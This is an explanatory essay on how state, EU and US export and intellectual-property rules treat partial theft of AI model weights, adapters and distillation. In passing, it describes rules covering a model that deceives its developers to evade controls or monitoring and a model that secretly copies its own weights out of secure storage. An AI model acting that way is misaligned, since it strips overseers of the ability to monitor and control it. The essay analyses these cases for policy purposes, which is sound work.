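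Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so this provision would not require a developer to report the theft of an entire frontier model until someone was hurt. By then the developer might struggle to connect the injury to the theft.

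The same provision covers altering weights, and changing even a few can matter. Setting three weights to zero reduced Llama 3 8B to guessing on science questions. If a frontier model has weights like these and someone is injured because an intruder changed them, the developer must report the incident, even though only six bytes changed. The developer would not have to report the theft of the whole model if nobody was hurt.

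Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The rule could cover a model that secretly copied its own weights elsewhere, but not a human who stole them.

Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers. This duty applies even if no injury has occurred, but the companies write the frameworks themselves, so they can largely decide how to treat a partial copy.

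California lawmakers deliberately narrowed the reporting rule. A September 2025 State Assembly committee analysis lists amendments that limited some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm".

The earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a broader rule. An incident counted if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists the "compromise or release of model weights" among the possible causes. The law firm Alston & Bird likewise describes unauthorized disclosure of weights as one of the events that developers would have had to report.

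That version came closest to basing the rule on what a part can do. The loss of a well-chosen half of a model's experts might have qualified, because such a half can program nearly as well as the full model, but the loss of a final matrix probably would not have.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and the legislature then rewrote it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same definition of a weight and the same injury condition as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the closer match may make it easier for large developers to comply in both states. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once they conclude, or have good reason to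 believe, that it has happened.

### Any amount under the EU code

The EU's code of practice is voluntary. Developers can follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act or show in another way that they comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

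The code's safety and security chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, covers the models that pose the greatest risks. It defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets of a model" from secure storage, whether by an unauthorized person or by the model itself. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning or reasonably suspecting that their model was involved.

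The definition sets no minimum amount and doesn't require injury. Read literally, it covers an intruder who opens a single shard and copies nothing. A failed break-in might be a "near miss", the code's term for a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. A developer may have to update the risk report it has given to regulators after a near miss.

Regulators would probably apply the five-day deadline both to ordinary theft and to a model that copies itself, because the definition of exfiltration includes both. The wording leaves some doubt about theft, since the deadline applies when the model's involvement *led to* the breach, which fits a model that copies itself better than one that somebody steals.

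The code's security measures also cover partial copies. Under the code, developers should keep a register of every device and location that stores a model's parameters, and set up alerts for copying to devices they don't manage. They should also protect the interfaces through which people use unreleased models, for instance by limiting the rate of output. Rate limits are relevant to the recovery of OpenAI's final layer, which required millions of requests.

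The code expects developers to defend against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Such a group could easily have afforded to recover a whole final matrix from one of OpenAI's models, for which the highest estimate was $8,000.

### The withdrawn export rule

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, an export rule covering advanced chips and model weights. The rule required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, with exceptions for some low-risk destinations. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but the department announced that month that it was withdrawing the rule.

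The rule's introduction describes weights as numerical parameters that training adjusts. It calls trained weights "valuable intellectual property" because a model's architecture and code are often public or easier to reproduce. By this reasoning, a part of a model is valuable to the extent that it reduces the training someone else has to do. But officials would have considered the model's performance, the destination and the recipient's security. The introduction gives no way to measure the value of a part.

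The rule did not require a licence for models whose weights anyone can download. It also placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface, the kind of access outsiders used to recover OpenAI's final layer.

### A final layer, half the experts and an adapter

Whether a final layer counts may depend on how someone obtained it. If an intruder copied the output matrix of a frontier model from a server, the numbers would be model weights under California and New York law, and the EU definition of exfiltration would apply. Carlini and colleagues instead calculated such a matrix from the model's answers. Nothing left secure storage, and the recovered numbers differed from the original weights because they were in unknown coordinates. The EU definition therefore probably doesn't cover this method, and it is doubtful whether the two state laws do. The copied and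 recovered matrices are about equally useless without the rest of the model.

Half of a model's experts would count as weights under all three texts, whichever ones the thief chose, even though the choice affects how well the copy works. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a well-chosen half scored about 95% on competition mathematics and a random half scored 0%. The EU code would require a report of either loss within five days. The two states would require a report only after an injury, which is more likely with the working half. The injury condition therefore roughly separates the two halves, but only after the harm it is meant to prevent has occurred.

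An adapter is harder to classify because it is a separate file. California's and New York's definitions refer to parameters *in* a frontier model, so lawyers could disagree about whether an adapter qualifies before someone adds it to the base weights. Both laws count fine-tuning computation as part of a model's training, which suggests that lawmakers meant to include adapters. The EU code is clearer because it treats fine-tuned versions as versions of the same model. Even if an adapter didn't count as weights under the code, it would probably be an "associated asset".

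Whether the laws cover an adapter also depends on its base model. An adapter for a small open model falls outside both state laws because the base isn't a frontier model, but anyone who stole the adapter could use it immediately. The laws are more likely to cover an adapter for a secret frontier model, but a thief couldn't use it without also stealing the base model.

### Trade secrets and copyright

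Trade-secret law is better suited to partial copies because it protects information rather than complete products. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it and can't easily find it out. An owner can have a claim even if someone took only a portion, as long as that portion is secret and valuable.

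A well-chosen half of the experts would easily meet this test. An adapter for a secret model is a closer case, since it has little value to anyone who doesn't have the base model. The final matrix has no obvious practical use, but OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues to keep even the widths of two models confidential. Each width is a single number, not a weight, so information about a model can be worth protecting even if that information can't run as a model. The same applies to the configuration and code in the Numbat repository, if they are genuine.

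How someone obtained the information also matters. The 2016 act allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made. A customer who calculated a model's final matrix from its answers could use this as a defense, although the company might reply that its terms of service forbid reverse engineering.

In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), competitors had used an automated program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a company's public website. A US appeals court held that this could still be unlawful even though anyone was free to look up individual quotes, because someone who collected enough of them could acquire a protected part of the secret database behind the website. A developer could make a similar argument against someone who recovered part of a model through millions of individually harmless requests.

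Whether copyright protects a model's weights is unsettled. US copyright requires a human author, and a training program sets the weights. Developers can argue that people chose the data, the architecture and the training method, but critics can answer that nobody chose any of the resulting numbers. If copyright doesn't protect weights, copying them isn't copyright infringement, whether the copy is partial or complete. Copyright does protect the code that runs a model, which is ordinary software.

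### Books inside models and copies of models

Courts have begun to consider the related question of whether a model contains copies of the works used to train it. In November 2025 a German court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its answers. An English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of the photographs used to train it. US courts have not yet decided the question.

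In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026), Lemley, a law professor, and Cooper, a computer scientist, think US courts applying current law will most likely take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract from it. They find this result unsatisfying and suggest changes to the law.

They are writing about books, songs and pictures inside models, not about copies of models, but part of their approach would carry over. They consider what someone can obtain from the stored numbers, regardless of the form in which the numbers are stored. By that standard, a compressed file could be a copy of a model even if none of its numbers matched the original's. A scrambled file would also qualify if the key was easy to work out. A model's final matrix would not, because nobody can recover the model from it.

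The comparison fails because a song has a fixed text that a court can check the model's output against, while a partial copy of a model could be judged by whether it can reproduce the full model's weights or its behaviour. These two tests can give opposite answers. The half of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that still writes good programs can never be used to recover the missing experts, but it does much of what the full model does. If behaviour is the test, a separately trained model that gives the same answers might be a copy too. That conclusion would be hard to reconcile with copyright law, which doesn't protect a method or a way of operating.

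The effort also differs greatly. Someone can often extract a memorized song with a short prompt, but Xu and colleagues used 50 billion tokens of training to repair a Llama model that lacked half its layers. A new model of the same size did nearly as well after the same training. Most of the repaired model's performance therefore came from the training rather than the remaining layers, so saying the researchers extracted it from those layers would be misleading.

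A functional test for partial copies therefore also has to limit how much data and computation the holder may use, and compare the result with what the same effort would achieve without the part. The FlexOlmo paper makes this kind of comparison in measuring how much private text can be extracted from a module. A model that had never seen the documents still reproduced 0.1% of them, so only extraction above that rate was evidence of memorization.

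Splitting a model could also complicate the question of whether it contains copies of books. A phrase table like Engram may hold part of what a model needs to recite a text, but nobody can read the table without the matrices and layers trained with it. Under a functional approach, the two pieces might contain a copy of the text only when combined.

### Why bytes are a poor measure

A rule that required a report once a certain share of a model's bytes had left would be simple and would exclude trivial losses, but it would treat some partial copies as more serious than they are and others as less serious.

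A large model file can be of little use. An attacker who had all but the first two of Llama 2 70B's 80 layers could not get a single correct written answer from the retrained copy. The original Vicuna download had as many numbers as the finished chatbot but did not work without LLaMA. The empty model *vacuum-16t* has a larger declared size than Numbat but consists almost entirely of zeros.

An adapter about 1% of the size of its base model can contain every difference between one user's version of the model and the public one. Anyone who can download the base model needs only the adapter to rebuild that version.

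The size of a file also depends on how precisely it stores each weight. At two bytes per weight, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B takes up about 72 gigabytes. Jha's version includes every expert but uses about three bits per weight, so it takes up 17.1 gigabytes, or 24% of that. The version with half the experts takes up 19.75 gigabytes at eight bits per weight. A rule that applied to copies larger than 25% of the original files, or 18 gigabytes, would cover the version with half the experts but not the one with all of them.

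Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that heavily compressed weights can be restored to a useful form. A rule that counted weights instead of bytes would not be affected by compression, but it would still treat a well-chosen half of the experts the same as a random half.

### Distillation transfers ability without weights

Someone can also copy much of what a model does without taking any of its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a model's answers to many prompts and trains another model to give the same answers.

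In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, warned that companies were distilling other companies' AI models on an industrial scale. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), they said six firms based in China had used large campaigns to extract abilities from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

Distillation works best when the new model is already capable. When Huang and colleagues hid every layer of Llama 2 70B, their attacker started from random weights, and the resulting model scored 0% on the written tests. A company with a strong model of its own starts from a far better position, and a thief with part of the original may too. Removing eight layers from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its mathematics score, but training it on the full model's answers recovered most of the loss.

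Rules about weights do not cover distillation, and neither does South Korea's "from scratch" criterion. Collecting a model's answers through a public service does not give access to its stored weights, so it isn't exfiltration under the EU code or theft of weights under the two state laws. The withdrawn export rule did not restrict such access either. Trade-secret law might apply if someone broke through a technical barrier to reach hidden reasoning, but ordinary answers are not secret from the customers who receive them.

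### Reporting harmful losses or every loss

A threshold based on function would require a report only if the stolen part works alone, works in a host that the thief could obtain, or makes the model substantially cheaper to rebuild. The main advantage is that regulators could concentrate on thefts that might cause harm. The attack results for Llama 2 70B show how regulators could measure a part's value: divide the amount it adds to the attacker's score by the gap between the attacker's score without it and the full model's score.

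The attacker's copy kept 22.6% of the original's average score when all layers were hidden, 74.9% when only the last two were hidden, and 21.7% when only the first two were hidden.

| Part the attacker holds | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All but the last two layers | (74.9 − 22.6) / (100 − 22.6) | 68% |
| All but the first two layers | (21.7 − 22.6) / (100 − 22.6) | about −1% |

Both parts contain 78 layers, yet only one of them would need a report.

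These values depend on the attacker. The copies started with random weights in the missing layers and had little training data. A thief with more data, or with a public version of the same model, could do much better. A developer would also need time to run such tests, and might not know within 72 hours or five days which files were stolen. The developer would be judging its own loss and would have an interest in finding it harmless.

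A thief could also steal a whole model in parts that don't work alone, for example by taking Numbat's supposed 772 shards one at a time. To cover this case, a functional threshold would have to apply to everything the thief might already hold, and the developer may be unable to find out what that is.

These problems are the best argument for reporting any loss. The rule is simple enough to apply in a few days and doesn't require predicting future repair methods. Even a useless stolen fragment is evidence that someone got past the developer's security, and the next theft could be larger.

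Critics can reply that such a rule has no natural lower limit. California's definition of a model weight covers a single number, and the EU definition covers unauthorized access even if nobody copies anything. Developers might report so many minor mistakes that regulators overlook a serious one. The rule would also seem more complete than it is, since it misses distillation and fragments calculated from a model's answers.

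The first objection is weaker if the initial report is short and confidential. California and New York already exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. There is a gap for distillation, but a functional threshold for stolen weights would leave the same gap. On balance, it makes more sense to report any loss from secure storage promptly and to use function to decide how serious the response should be.

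The EU code already partly separates the two steps. Developers send basic information first, update it at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must report the model involved, the chain of events and the cause. The code does not specifically require them to report which weights were taken, at what precision, or whether the thief could obtain a model in which the weights would work.
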